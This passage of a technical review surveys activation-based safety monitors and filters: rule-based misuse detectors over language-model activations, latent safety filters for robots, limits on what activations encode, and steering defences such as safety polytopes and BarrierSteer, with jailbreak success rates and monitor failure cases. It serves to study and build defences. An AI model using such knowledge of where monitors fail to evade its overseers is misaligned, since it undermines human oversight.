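The second row is the most relevant to the argument about rules because its classifier reads the same kind of activations but learns each category as a whole. Its AUROC is only slightly lower, and three quarters of its false alarms come from two categories, phishing (FPR 35%) and elections (12%). The developers list 9,000 misuse conversations and no benign ones as its training data. A probe trained on both might have raised fewer false alarms, so the comparison doesn't show that rules are generally more precise than label-fitted regions.

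A rule can avoid some false alarms. In one benign conversation, a user asks an assistant how to group, join and rank data in a database, and the assistant mentions that a badly formed query might return arbitrary results. All the other monitors flagged this as an attack, but the rule for malicious database commands did not, because it requires both that the model write a query and that the syntax be wrong.

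When nobody tried to disguise the misuse, reading activations had little advantage over having a capable language model read the text. GPT-4, given the definitions behind the rules, caught an average of 94% of misuse conversations, the same as the rules over activations. Its average false positive rate was higher, at about 6% against 1%, mainly because it flagged 30% of the benign conversations about elections. Without the definitions it flagged none of those, but it caught less election propaganda (66% instead of 85%). The definition may be too broad, because the election rule, "create content AND electoral politics", also describes a neutral article about a party's programme.

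The detector was trained on English texts but also worked in Spanish and Mandarin. On four randomly chosen categories, the true positive rate ranged from 86% to 100% in English, 95% to 97% in Spanish, and 86% to 98% in Mandarin, with a false positive rate of at most 2%. The developers also reused the texts and rules on Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B, with a new detector for each model. Smaller models sometimes gave noisier readings, but the developers say the rules partly offset this by requiring several elements together.

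The FPR did not stay low on all ordinary conversations. The developers ran the monitor on 1,000 conversations from two collections. It raised an alarm in 8.8% of those from UltraChat, which contains chats with an assistant, and 0.8% of those from DialogueSum, which contains everyday dialogues. The UltraChat rate may be higher because any of the monitor's nine rules can raise an alarm. If each fired independently on 1% of conversations, at least one would fire on 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%, of them. Another possible reason is that people often ask assistants to write things, and even a harmless newsletter with a "click here" link satisfies the phishing rule. The developers don't break the rate down by rule, so neither explanation is certain.

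The false positive rate on the curated conversations also varied between experiments. When the developers compared sources of activations, the version that used attention outputs had a false positive rate of 14% for e-commerce scams and 9% for racism, although both rates are 0% in the main results.

A more basic limitation is that the same team designed the rules and the test scenarios, and the same model wrote the training texts and the test conversations. A scam written to fit the team's idea of a tax scam will probably contain the elements in the team's rule, but a real scam might not.

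The developers partly address this with a tool that drafts elements, rules and training texts from a description. On samples from three existing benchmarks, monitors built with the tool caught 97% of the politically risky texts, 91% and 98% of two kinds of hateful text, and 76% of the phishing requests. But the developers report only the true positive rate for these samples, and a monitor that always raised an alarm would score 100% on that measure.

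### An earlier rule language for images

Rules over concepts had already appeared in work on image classifiers. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, defined a small logical language called Con_spec. Its basic statement compares the strength of two concepts. For a network that sorts pictures into cats, dogs, birds, cars and trucks, a developer could write

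predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears.

Under this rule, whenever the network answers "truck", its activation must register wheels more strongly than ears. A violation suggests that the answer is wrong, or that the network reached it for the wrong reason. Rules can also restrict the answer based on what the picture contains. For example, if a picture contains metal and wheels but no ears, the answer should be "car" or "truck".

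Mangal and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to represent pictures and text as vectors in the same space, to measure a concept's strength. They averaged CLIP's vectors for several captions that mention a concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to get a direction for that concept. They then trained a linear map from the classifier's activations to CLIP's space. They scored a concept as stronger the more closely the mapped activation aligned with its direction. This method needs no pictures with labelled concepts, whereas *GAVEL*'s detector needs hundreds of texts for each element.

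The researchers wrote 522 rules, each a comparison, for a classifier with ten classes. On test pictures of trucks, most of the rules held with high probability, except for those involving text on the vehicle. To seek proof for whole regions, the researchers drew boxes around the activations of each class, much like the boxes in benign-fitted monitors, and had a solver search each box for any point that broke a rule. The rules held only in small regions, and some of the boxes without violations contained just one picture's activation.

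Large boxes contain many points that no real picture would produce, so a violation at one of those points may not matter in practice. A runtime monitor avoids this problem because it checks only the activations produced by the inputs the network receives. Mangal and colleagues suggested using Con_spec as a runtime monitor but left it for future work.

### Declared failures in robots

With a robot, it may be too late to act once the forbidden condition is true. Suppose a robot yanks an open bag of sweets up by its closed end. For a moment the sweets are still inside, but no movement by the robot can keep them there. A useful safe region has to exclude this state as well as the spill.

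*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents "latent safety filters". A safety filter checks each action that a robot's controller or human operator proposes and replaces any that would lead to failure. A latent safety filter uses a world model, a neural network that turns camera images into an activation z and predicts how z will change after each possible action.

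People first define what counts as a failure. In one simulated task, a robot has to lift a green block from between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but a red block counts as fallen once its angle to the ground is less than 1 radian, or about 57 degrees. The researchers used such conditions to label recorded images, then trained a classifier ℓ(z) on them to give negative values for failures and positive values for everything else.

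Reachability analysis then finds the states from which failure is unavoidable. It assigns each state the value

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. The maximum means that the robot takes the best available action at every step. The minimum means that the value reflects the worst moment along the way, however well things go afterwards.

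For example, let ℓ be 2 when a red block is upright, 1 when it is tipping over and −1 when it has fallen. A fallen block stays down, so its value is −1. If every action from the tipping state ends in a fall, the value of that state is min(1, −1) = −1, even though the block has not fallen yet. From the upright state, a gentle pull keeps the block upright, so the value is min(2, 2) = 2. The failure set contains only the fallen state, but the unsafe set also contains the tipping state.

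In practice there are too many states to calculate V exactly, so the researchers trained another network to approximate it. They did this inside the world model so that the robot didn't have to knock over more blocks. When they replayed a run in which the red blocks fell, the approximation of V became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the failure classifier detected the failure only at the last step, step 28.

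At run time, the filter predicts the state the proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the best predicted value.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, where they could compute the correct answer for every state. Using camera images, the filter misclassified 2.4% of states, compared with 1.9% for a filter that knew the car's exact position. Most of its mistakes were overly cautious. In the block task, the unfiltered controller knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 attempts. The filter reduced this to 20% and raised the share of successful lifts from 64% to 80%.

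They also tested the filter on a real robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. A controller trained on risky demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those 4 runs lost only one sweet. The filter made no difference to spills with a controller that had learned a safer grip, which lost a single sweet in one of 15 runs both with and without it.

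The same failure condition didn't protect other kinds of bag equally well. The filter prevented spills from Skittles bags in new colours, but not from the stiffer bags of plain and peanut M&Ms, because the world model's predictions were wrong. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the model recognised these bags but had no experience of how they move. To avoid relying on such predictions, some later filters also treat unfamiliar states as unsafe.

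The method also needs some examples of failure, because a world model can only flag outcomes it can predict. The researchers recorded 150 deliberate spills for the Skittles task.

### Naming the constraint with a picture

A latent safety filter must be retrained whenever the condition changes. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training one filter for many possible conditions. At run time, the user supplies a picture of an outcome to avoid, such as objects in a forbidden part of a table.

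The filter converts the picture into an activation z_c and treats a state as a failure if its activation is similar enough to z_c. A small network, the projector, first maps both activations into a space where similarity should match what users mean by "similar". For the simulated car, the researchers trained the projector to give high similarity to pictures that show the car in nearby positions. During the filter's training, any recorded image could serve as the forbidden outcome, and the filter learned values V(z; z_c) that depend on both the current state and that image.

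A threshold determines how similar is too similar. Agrawal and colleagues set it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples. They rank pairs of images that count as similar from highest measured similarity to lowest. With 99 such pairs and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the similarity of the 90th pair. At least 90% of new pairs that really are similar should then be recognised as such, if they come from the same source as the original 99. This guarantee covers only the similarity measure, so the filter can still miss a danger because of errors in the learned values.

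In the car simulation, the researchers tested one adaptable filter with 50 different pictures. It kept the car safe for 92.4% of the starting points where safety was possible, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. Without the projector, the adaptable filter's balanced accuracy fell from 0.942 to 0.755, so distance between raw activations was a poor indicator of what the user wanted to avoid.

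The researchers then had a robot arm sweep small objects towards forbidden areas in 30 recorded runs. With the adaptable filter, the objects came too close to these areas less than 2% of the time. Three conventional filters were each trained for one area. When a user's picture showed a place between two of those areas, only the adaptable filter detected the danger.

A picture is easy to supply, but what it forbids depends on the projector. In the sweeping task, Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector on the positions of objects, so a picture of chocolates in a corner forbids putting objects in that corner and can't be used to ban chocolates. They also assume that the picture resembles the world model's training images.

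### What people fix and what still has to be trained

All four systems combine a human decision with learned components:

| System | What people specify | What training or calibration supplies |
|---|---|---|
| *GAVEL* | The elements and the formula that joins them | The detector and its thresholds |
| Mangal and colleagues | Which concept must be stronger than which | CLIP and the map into its space |
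| Nakamura and colleagues | What counts as a failure | The world model, failure classifier and values |
| Agrawal and colleagues | A picture of the outcome to avoid | The world model, similarity measure, threshold and values |

The failure classifier for robots comes close to a label-fitted region, because its boundary depends on images labelled safe or unsafe. But people state a condition first, and the labels follow from it. Anyone can check whether the classifier follows the 57-degree condition. The difference from a label-fitted region is smaller for the Skittles, where people labelled spills by eye. *GAVEL*'s thresholds also depend partly on harmful examples, because its developers tuned them on misuse conversations from the nine categories they tested.

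The main argument for rules is that people can still inspect and change the written part separately. An alarm from *GAVEL* comes with the rule that fired and the tokens that triggered it. An operator who finds the election rule too broad can add "AND conspiratorial" without retraining anything, because a detector for that element already exists. A new element requires new texts and another round of training.

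The formula also determines the outcome directly, whereas a detector given a rule as text may not apply it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested activation probes and guard models, which are language models that check text for violations. Deleting or replacing the rule did not change any detector's accuracy. One guard model located the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, yet replacing that clause with one that permitted the behaviour barely changed its verdict. With a Boolean formula, changing AND to OR changes the result whenever only one of the two elements is present. The detectors that supply the formula's elements may still fail to capture what the rule's words mean.

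Critics can object that writing rules takes a lot of work and that the results depend on how finely people divide up behaviour. A rule against hate speech has to list every variant if the elements are too narrow, and the false alarms return if they are too broad. *GAVEL* recommends starting from one concrete misuse, such as automating a particular financial scam by phone, and choosing a few elements that describe it. The developers expect language models to draft most rules and organisations to share them. In response to the worry that any set of rules is subjective, they say each organisation could choose the rules that suit it. This sharing is still mostly a plan. In July 2026, SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* reported that the developers were presenting the method at the Black Hat security conference and that it was still a research project.

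The more serious objection is that a rule covers only harms that someone has anticipated. The developers reply that having to define violations explicitly is a strength where precision matters, because operators can see exactly what the system forbids. That is a good argument for using rules against known dangers, but it doesn't help with unknown ones. Drafting rules automatically doesn't solve the problem either, since the tool starts from a person's description of the misuse. The developers suggest running rules alongside content moderation and safety training, rather than relying on them as a complete defence.

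## Can a specification about behaviour be carried over exactly into representation space?

People usually state safety conditions about the world, such as that the red blocks must stay upright or that passwords must not leave the company. A monitor that reads activations can enforce such a condition only if the activations differ between situations that meet it and situations that violate it. Often they don't differ, and then no choice of region avoids errors.

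### The induced latent safe set

Let x be a complete description of a situation and z = Φ(x) the resulting activation. The encoder Φ covers every step between the world and the activation, including the camera or the prompt. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, define the induced latent safe set as

S_z = { z : no unsafe x has Φ(x) = z }.

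A monitor that passes only activations to which the encoder maps no unsafe situation will never pass an unsafe situation. But it may reject safe ones, because the encoder can map a safe and an unsafe situation to the same activation.

The situations that share an activation z form the fibre of z. A fibre is contaminated if some of its situations are safe and others are not. A monitor that reads only z treats every situation in a fibre the same way, so on a contaminated fibre it either misses an unsafe situation or flags a safe one. A specification therefore carries over exactly only if no fibre is contaminated.

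Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, illustrate this with a system that has two quantities, x₁ and x₂, and an encoder that keeps only x₁, so z = x₁. Suppose the system is safe when x₁ + x₂/2 is at most 1, and x₂ ranges from 0 to 0.8. The latent safe set then contains the values of z up to 0.6, because 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 when x₂ is 0.8. The fibre at z = 0.8 is contaminated because the system is safe if x₂ is 0.2 but unsafe if x₂ is 0.6. If x₂ has no upper limit, every fibre contains an unsafe state, so the latent safe set is empty.

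Watching z over time helps only if the missing quantity affects how z changes. The researchers simulated a cart that balances a pole on a track, with an encoder that keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but drops the cart's position. They compared two runs in which the pole started at the same angle. The cart started at rest in the middle of the track in one run, and 1.5 metres to one side and moving in the other. The activations and motor commands were identical throughout, yet one cart ran off the track after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8. Checking the encoder's predictions would not have caught this either, because the pole moved exactly as predicted.

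This limit applies to both fitted and imposed regions, but it tends to cause different errors in each. The induced latent safe set excludes a contaminated fibre, so the safe situations in that fibre raise false alarms. A benign-fitted region will usually include the fibre if its safe situations are common in the recordings, and the monitor then misses the unsafe ones.

### Allowing a margin

Designers can sometimes accept contaminated fibres if they know how much safety can vary along each one. Let h(x) measure how safe a situation is, with negative values for unsafe ones. For each fibre, *Latent Safety Filters* picks one reference situation and defines the fibre defect D(z) as the largest drop in h from that reference to any other situation on the fibre that the system can reach. If a monitor's safety estimate φ(z) is no higher than h at the reference, then

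h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z).

In the example with two quantities, h = 1 − x₁ − x₂/2. With x₂ = 0 as the reference, D is 0.4. At z = 0.5 the estimate of h is 0.5, so the true value is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the system is safe.

Lutkus and colleagues had already derived a separate margin for errors in predicting how z will change. A low prediction error does not imply a small fibre defect. For the cart and pole, the 2026 paper compared encoders that compress four numbers into two, with and without extra training to make the cart's position recoverable. Prediction errors were similar in both groups, but the extra training reduced the median estimated defect from 0.803 to 0.032, on a scale where h is 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at its edge. After both margins were subtracted, 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra training still had a region that could be treated as safe, compared with none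 of the 29 usable encoders without it. The margins are estimated from sampled runs, so they help to choose an encoder but don't prove that it is safe.

### The overlap theorem

Computing the fibre defect requires the true state, which designers often don't know. They may only have a log of actions, each labelled as safe or as a hazard according to what happened next. Such a log rarely shows a contaminated fibre directly, because a neural network almost never produces exactly the same activation for two camera images. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) therefore groups cases with similar activations and similar actions into cells, and defines the overlap as the share of safe cases whose cell also contains a hazard.

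The theorem applies to filters that make one decision per cell. Any such filter that accepts no logged hazard must refuse at least the overlap share of the safe cases, and one such filter refuses exactly that share.

The proof takes a few lines. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe cases and bⱼ hazards. To accept no hazard, the filter has to refuse every cell in which bⱼ is at least 1, and this refuses all the safe cases in those cells too. Their share of all safe cases is

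D₀ = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells),

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses those cells and accepts all others reaches this minimum.

Suppose a log contains 100 safe cases and 10 hazards in three cells:

| Cell | Safe cases | Hazards | Decision if no hazard may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | accept |
| B | 30 | 2 | refuse |
| C | 10 | 8 | refuse |

The filter refuses 30 + 10 = 40 of the 100 safe cases, so the overlap is 40%. If the designers let it accept cell B as well, it refuses only 10% of the safe cases but misses two of the ten hazards. The overlap can therefore depend heavily on a few hazards, or even on a few wrong labels.

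The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. If each case had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, and the theorem would impose no limit. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size, but it doesn't limit a trained classifier, which can give different answers for cases in the same cell.

### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian compared three encoders in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball past a randomly placed block to a goal. The encoders receive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

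One encoder came from a world model trained to predict what happens next, without safety labels. Another came from the same kind of world model trained with the labels as well. A separate safety encoder learned from the labels alone. The researchers trained the same small classifier on each encoder's output and set each threshold on held-out hazards so that the filter would accept about 2% of hazards. They also made 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair differ only in the block's position, which makes the same action safe in one and a hazard in the other.

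| | World model | World model with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Hazards due to the block that the filter accepts | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The plain world model's activations contained almost no information about the block. They were nearly identical for the two scenes of a pair, and the model's filter refused both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116. The filter accepted only 2% of hazards overall but 15.3% of those due to the block. The overall rate was low because most hazards involved walls.

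The separate encoder roughly halved the refusals. With its filter, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter, and collisions fell from 48% of runs to 7%. The other two filters had fewer collisions, 4% and 1%, but in most runs they stopped the ball before it reached a goal.

With 50 groups of activations instead of 100, the separate encoder's overlap was 0.52 to 0.54, and with 200 it was 0.37. It had the lowest overlap of the three each time. The comparison covers only one environment. The separate encoder also has a different architecture and a much shorter output, 20 numbers instead of 192, so its advantage may not come only from where the labels entered the training.

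Contaminated fibres can't explain all the refusals either. When the researchers gave the same kind of classifier the full state, including the block's exact position, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than it refused with the separate encoder's output. The full state leaves nothing out, but the encoder's output was apparently easier for a small classifier to use.

A better encoder can recover only what the observation contains. If two situations produce the same camera image and sensor readings, every encoder maps them to the same activation, and designers need another sensor to tell them apart.

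### Language models rarely merge prompts

Language models seem to drop much less of their input than the world model in the maze. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under standard forms of training, different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. They compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no two prompts with the same activation. They also reconstructed 20-token prompts exactly from the activations of one layer of GPT-2 Small.

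If x is the prompt alone, every fibre therefore contains a single prompt, and none is contaminated. But a specification usually concerns more than the prompt. For example, an assistant may be about to send a file of passwords to an outside address that belongs to either the company's backup provider or a thief. If nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two cases, nothing in the activations does either. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt and activation can precede both a harmless answer and a harmful one.

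Different activations can also be too close to tell apart reliably. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) showed that the final activations of certain long prompts that differ at one token can be closer together than a computer's number format can represent. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no identical activations in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding to 8 bits, but found a few after rounding to 4 bits. Among the prompts that were hardest to distinguish, changing a token moved the activation less in long prompts than in short ones.

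Numbers may be particularly hard to distinguish by their activations. *TIDE* (2026) swapped single tokens in otherwise identical sentences and measured the distance between the activations in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model. For some pairs of tokens, the distance stayed small in all but the last few layers, and for numbers it could remain small even in those layers. A rule with a numerical limit, such as a maximum dose of a medicine, would depend on such differences.

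### The information ceiling

An activation can't contain more information about an outcome than the input from which the model computed it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes this as

I(Y; A | O) = 0,

where Y is the outcome, O is everything a monitor could observe instead of the activation, and A = f(O) is the activation. The formula means that for anyone who already knows O, learning A doesn't change the probability of any outcome. The reason is that any rule h applied to A is also a rule applied to O, namely h(f(O)). The best possible monitor of the input is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible monitor of the activation.

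"Best possible" is a strong condition, because such a monitor might have to repeat the model's whole computation. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but someone who is given the factors doesn't have to find them. An activation can save work in the same way, for example when a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning. A probe that beats a text classifier shows that the classifier failed to extract something from the text, but not that the activation contains private knowledge or a hidden intention.

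The ceiling applies only if O includes everything the model received. If a text monitor sees the answer but not the developer's hidden instructions, the activations can contain information the monitor lacks. Gao argues that anyone who compares text monitors with activation monitors should state any input the text monitor didn't receive.

### Activation patterns as specifications

A specification about the network's own answer avoids the problem of contaminated fibres. An image classifier computes its answer from the activation at each layer, so two images with the same activation at a given layer always get the same answer. The set of activations that lead to the answer "1" therefore corresponds exactly to the set of images that the network classifies as 1. This set of activations is usually too complicated to write down, but researchers can look for a simpler region and prove that it lies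 inside the set.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) proposed using neural activation patterns as specifications in formal verification, which tries to prove a property for every input in a region instead of testing examples. The region usually contains images that differ only slightly from a known one. But two real handwritten digits of the same class differ much more than these regions allow, so proofs about the regions around training images covered none of the test images.

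An activation pattern lists some neurons that must be on and others that must be off, and leaves the rest free. To find one for a class, Geng and colleagues run the training images through the network and list every neuron that is in the same state for at least a share δ of them. In a small example with six neurons, ten training points all agree on five neurons, while the remaining neuron is off for eight points and on for two. The pattern is then

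(on, free, off, on, off, on)

for any δ above 0.8. At δ = 0.8 the second neuron also has to be off, which excludes two of the points. So a lower δ gives a stricter pattern. The method resembles the on/off monitors from 2018, which stored whole strings and allowed a few mismatches anywhere, but here the training data determine which neurons may vary.

For the digit 1 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the choice of δ had the following effect on the test images:

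| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, a verification program proved that the network answers "1" for every input that follows the pattern, however different from the training images. At δ = 1.00, the program found inputs that follow the pattern but get another answer. The 84% refers only to images of the digit 1, although the paper's abstract gives it as a share of all of MNIST. Across all ten digits, 78% of the test images follow their own digit's pattern at this setting.

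The inputs that follow no pattern form what Geng and colleagues call the unspecified region. The proof gives no guarantee for these inputs, although the network may still classify them correctly. A monitor that raised an alarm on everything outside the pattern for 1 would flag 16% of ordinary 1s.

The authors call such a pattern a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit. However, the training images determine its shape, so it is a fitted region rather than a specification that people wrote in advance. People did specify beforehand that the network must answer "1" throughout the region, and the proof establishes this, but they did not specify what a 1 looks like. If the network consistently mistook certain 7s for 1s, those images could follow the pattern for 1 and the proof would still hold. At δ = 0.99, 24 of the 10,000 test images follow the pattern of a digit other than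 their label, though some such images are also hard for people to read.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe these specifications as learned in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*. They call the difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem, because people use machine learning where they can't write down a precise definition, but verifying the result requires one. Their new method starts from a detailed pattern and frees one neuron at a time, restoring its constraint if the verification program can no longer prove the property. The final boundary therefore depends on what the program can prove as well as on the data, which brings the region closer to an imposed one.

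One example is a collision-avoidance network for drones, tested on the situations in which it advises a weak left turn. The neighbourhoods of three reference points covered 4.23% of these situations. A pattern learned from all of them covered 26.36%, and removing its constraints on unnecessary neurons raised this to 32.43%, so about two thirds remained without a guarantee. For VGG-19, a large image classifier from 2014, the neurons that matter could be estimated, but a formal proof was still impractical.

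## What lies between a purely learned and a purely imposed region?

Activation patterns are learned from data, but people choose the property that must be proved about them. In other designs, people may choose only the type of boundary and use labelled examples to set its position. They may also write a policy that a language model turns into training examples, or specify certain failures in advance and use a limit fitted to data to cover states that nobody anticipated.

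### The Safety Polytope

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) use a polytope, a region enclosed by flat boundaries like a cube or a pyramid, as the safe region of a language model. They decide in advance that the boundaries are flat and that a safe activation must lie on the right side of every one. Labelled examples determine where the boundaries go, so the region is label-fitted.

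The idea comes from research on learning constraints from demonstrations. In that setting, any mixture of safe behaviours is also safe, so safe demonstrations alone are enough to define a safe polytope. Computing this polytope exactly is impractical in thousands of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues learn the boundaries by training a classifier, which also requires harmful examples.

A small trained network, the concept encoder, first turns an activation from layer 20 into a vector f of 16,384 features. Each constraint k has a direction φₖ and a limit ξₖ, and the amount by which an example exceeds the limit is

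vₖ = φₖ·f − ξₖ.

The safe region contains the activations for which no vₖ is above zero. Its boundaries are flat in the space of features, but they can bend in the representation space because the encoder includes a ReLU. Training minimises

L = Σ_safe Σₖ [κ + vₖ]₊ + Σ_harmful [κ − vⱼ]₊ + penalties,

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, κ is a safety margin, and j is the constraint assigned to a harmful example, usually the one it violates most. The penalties keep the directions short and most features at zero.

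Suppose κ is 1 and there are two constraints. A safe example with v₁ = −3 and v₂ = −0.5 adds nothing to the loss for the first constraint but adds 0.5 for the second, because it is too close to that boundary. A harmful example with v₁ = 2 and v₂ = −4 adds nothing if training has assigned it to the first constraint. The constraints can specialise because a harmful example only has to break one of them, while a safe example has to satisfy them all. In one trained polytope, one constraint reacted most strongly to kidnapping and another to bullying, although the labels distinguished only safe from unsafe.

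When an activation h falls outside the region, the system looks for a replacement h′ that satisfies all the constraints with the smallest total change, ‖h − h′‖₁. Activation capping solves a similar problem for a single flat boundary, where a formula gives the answer. No such formula exists for many boundaries applied to an encoder's output, so the system takes 100 small optimisation steps for each token. These steps balance the size of the change against the remaining violations and may end before the activation reaches the safe region.

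The researchers trained the polytope on the three most effective of eight attack methods for each model. They then tested it against all eight and an adaptive attack, which refines its prompts against the model it is attacking. They also trained an MLP, an ordinary neural-network classifier, with the same number of parameters as the polytope and used it for steering in the same way. The table gives averages over the nine attacks. The MLP averages were calculated from the published results for each attack. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

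| | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no steering | 12.92% | 55.77% | 27.57% |
| Attack success, polytope | 0.26% | 3.25% | 11.81% |
| Attack success, MLP | 5.06% | 40.55% | 16.38% |
| MMLU, without and with the polytope | 45.8%, 45.7% | 63.4%, 63.3% | 52.7%, 52.7% |
| Classification accuracy, polytope | 91.2% | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| Classification accuracy, MLP | 97.3% | 92.9% | 87.6% |

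On all three models, the MLP classified activations more accurately but worked less well for steering. Accuracy measures only how well a boundary separates recorded activations. Steering also depends on the slope of the score in the gaps between them, so an accurate detector may still be a poor basis for corrections.

The high average for Qwen2 comes almost entirely from the adaptive attack, which succeeded every time with or without the polytope. Under many attacks, the steered Ministral model produced incoherent text, which counts as a successful defence even though the text is useless.

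A benchmark score measured after steering is also a poor guide to how often the same region would raise a false alarm. On MMLU, Ministral's score fell from 63.4% to 28.5% in a variant that wrote "Sorry" whenever the polytope flagged a token. The polytope must have flagged many harmless exam questions, and steering presumably preserved the score because the corrections were too small to change the answers.

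The number of boundaries a polytope needs depends on the features. Chen and colleagues found that attack success levelled off at about 20 boundaries on Llama2 and 30 on the other two models. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, trained a separate polytope for each of 14 categories of harm, using features from a sparse autoencoder. On Qwen3.5-9B, two boundaries worked best for 12 categories and three for another, with accuracies between 94.9% and 99.0%. They report no result for the remaining category. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy on child abuse was 83.3% with two boundaries and the autoencoder, but 93.1% with five boundaries and no autoencoder. All these accuracies were measured on examples from the same dataset as the training examples, without any attacks.

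### Trained classifiers as barriers

Engineers who keep a machine within limits often use a control barrier function, a function b that is positive in the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller restricts how fast b may fall:

(rate of change of b) ≥ −αb,

where α is a positive number. Suppose α is 0.5. When b is 2, it may fall by at most 1 per unit of time, and when b is 0 it may not fall at all. When b is −2, it has to rise by at least 1. A system that obeys this condition slows down as it approaches the boundary, and it moves back if it starts outside.

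For a robot arm, engineers can often derive b from known distances and speeds. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, use a trained classifier of activations instead. Their system, BarrierSteer, treats the change u from one token's activation to the next as the motion to control. If that motion would break the condition, the system replaces it with the closest one that satisfies

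∇b(h)·u + αb(h) ≥ 0,

where ∇b(h) is the direction in which b rises fastest. The condition on u is prior and comes from control theory. The barrier b is learned from labelled answers.

The classifiers are neural networks with five layers, so their boundaries can curve. To enforce several at once, BarrierSteer combines their values into

B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + …),

a smooth function that is never above the smallest of the values. Here κ controls how closely B follows the minimum. With b₁ = 1, b₂ = 3 and κ = 1, B is about 0.87. Whenever B is at least zero, every b is too. A formula then gives the correction directly, which took 2.4 milliseconds per steered token on Qwen2-1.5B. The Safety Polytope's optimisation took 191.

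Tran and colleagues tested both methods on harmful behaviours that were not in the training data. The attack success rates were:

| | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine standard attacks, no steering | 19.5% | 51.2% | 6.1% | 23.9% |
| Safety Polytope | 8.0% | 23.9% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| BarrierSteer | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Adaptive attack, no steering | 70% | 74% | 72% | 62% |
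| Safety Polytope | 67% | 70% | 76% | 63% |
| BarrierSteer | 53% | 20% | 2% | 25% |

The polytope did much worse here than in its developers' own tests. On Llama2, for example, they reported that it cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 60% to 2%. How the data was split may explain part of the difference. The original experiment held out a fifth of the attack prompts, so the same harmful behaviours could appear in both training and testing. It also matters that the second test comes from the developers of a competing method.

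BarrierSteer's main theorem is that its correction satisfies the barrier condition, so an activation inside the combined safe region stays inside and one outside moves back towards it. The theorem holds locally, for smooth barriers and for steps short enough that the change is close to linear. It doesn't establish that the barrier separates safe text from harmful text, and Tran and colleagues state that they offer no worst-case guarantee for what the model writes. In the Gemma tests, for example, the standard attacks never succeeded and the adaptive attack succeeded about half the time, although the same theorem applied to both.

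Stronger steering can reduce these failures, but it can also make the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success from 25% to 3%, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless questions from 29% to 77% and lowered the MMLU score from 56% to 38%. Even with α at 0.01, the model scored 13% on school mathematics problems, down from 25% without steering. Several other steering methods scored about the same, as did BarrierSteer with α at 0.001, so something in the shared test procedure may have caused the drop.

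A stricter mathematical condition still depends on a learned score. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, keep a toxicity score at least a distance ε from its limit, using a penalty that grows without bound as the remaining margin shrinks to zero. They prove that the margin holds for an idealised transformer whose activations change continuously and whose first token the controller can adjust freely. They state that the result concerns this idealised model and the score, not the behaviour of a deployed language model.

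### How many harmful examples a probe needs

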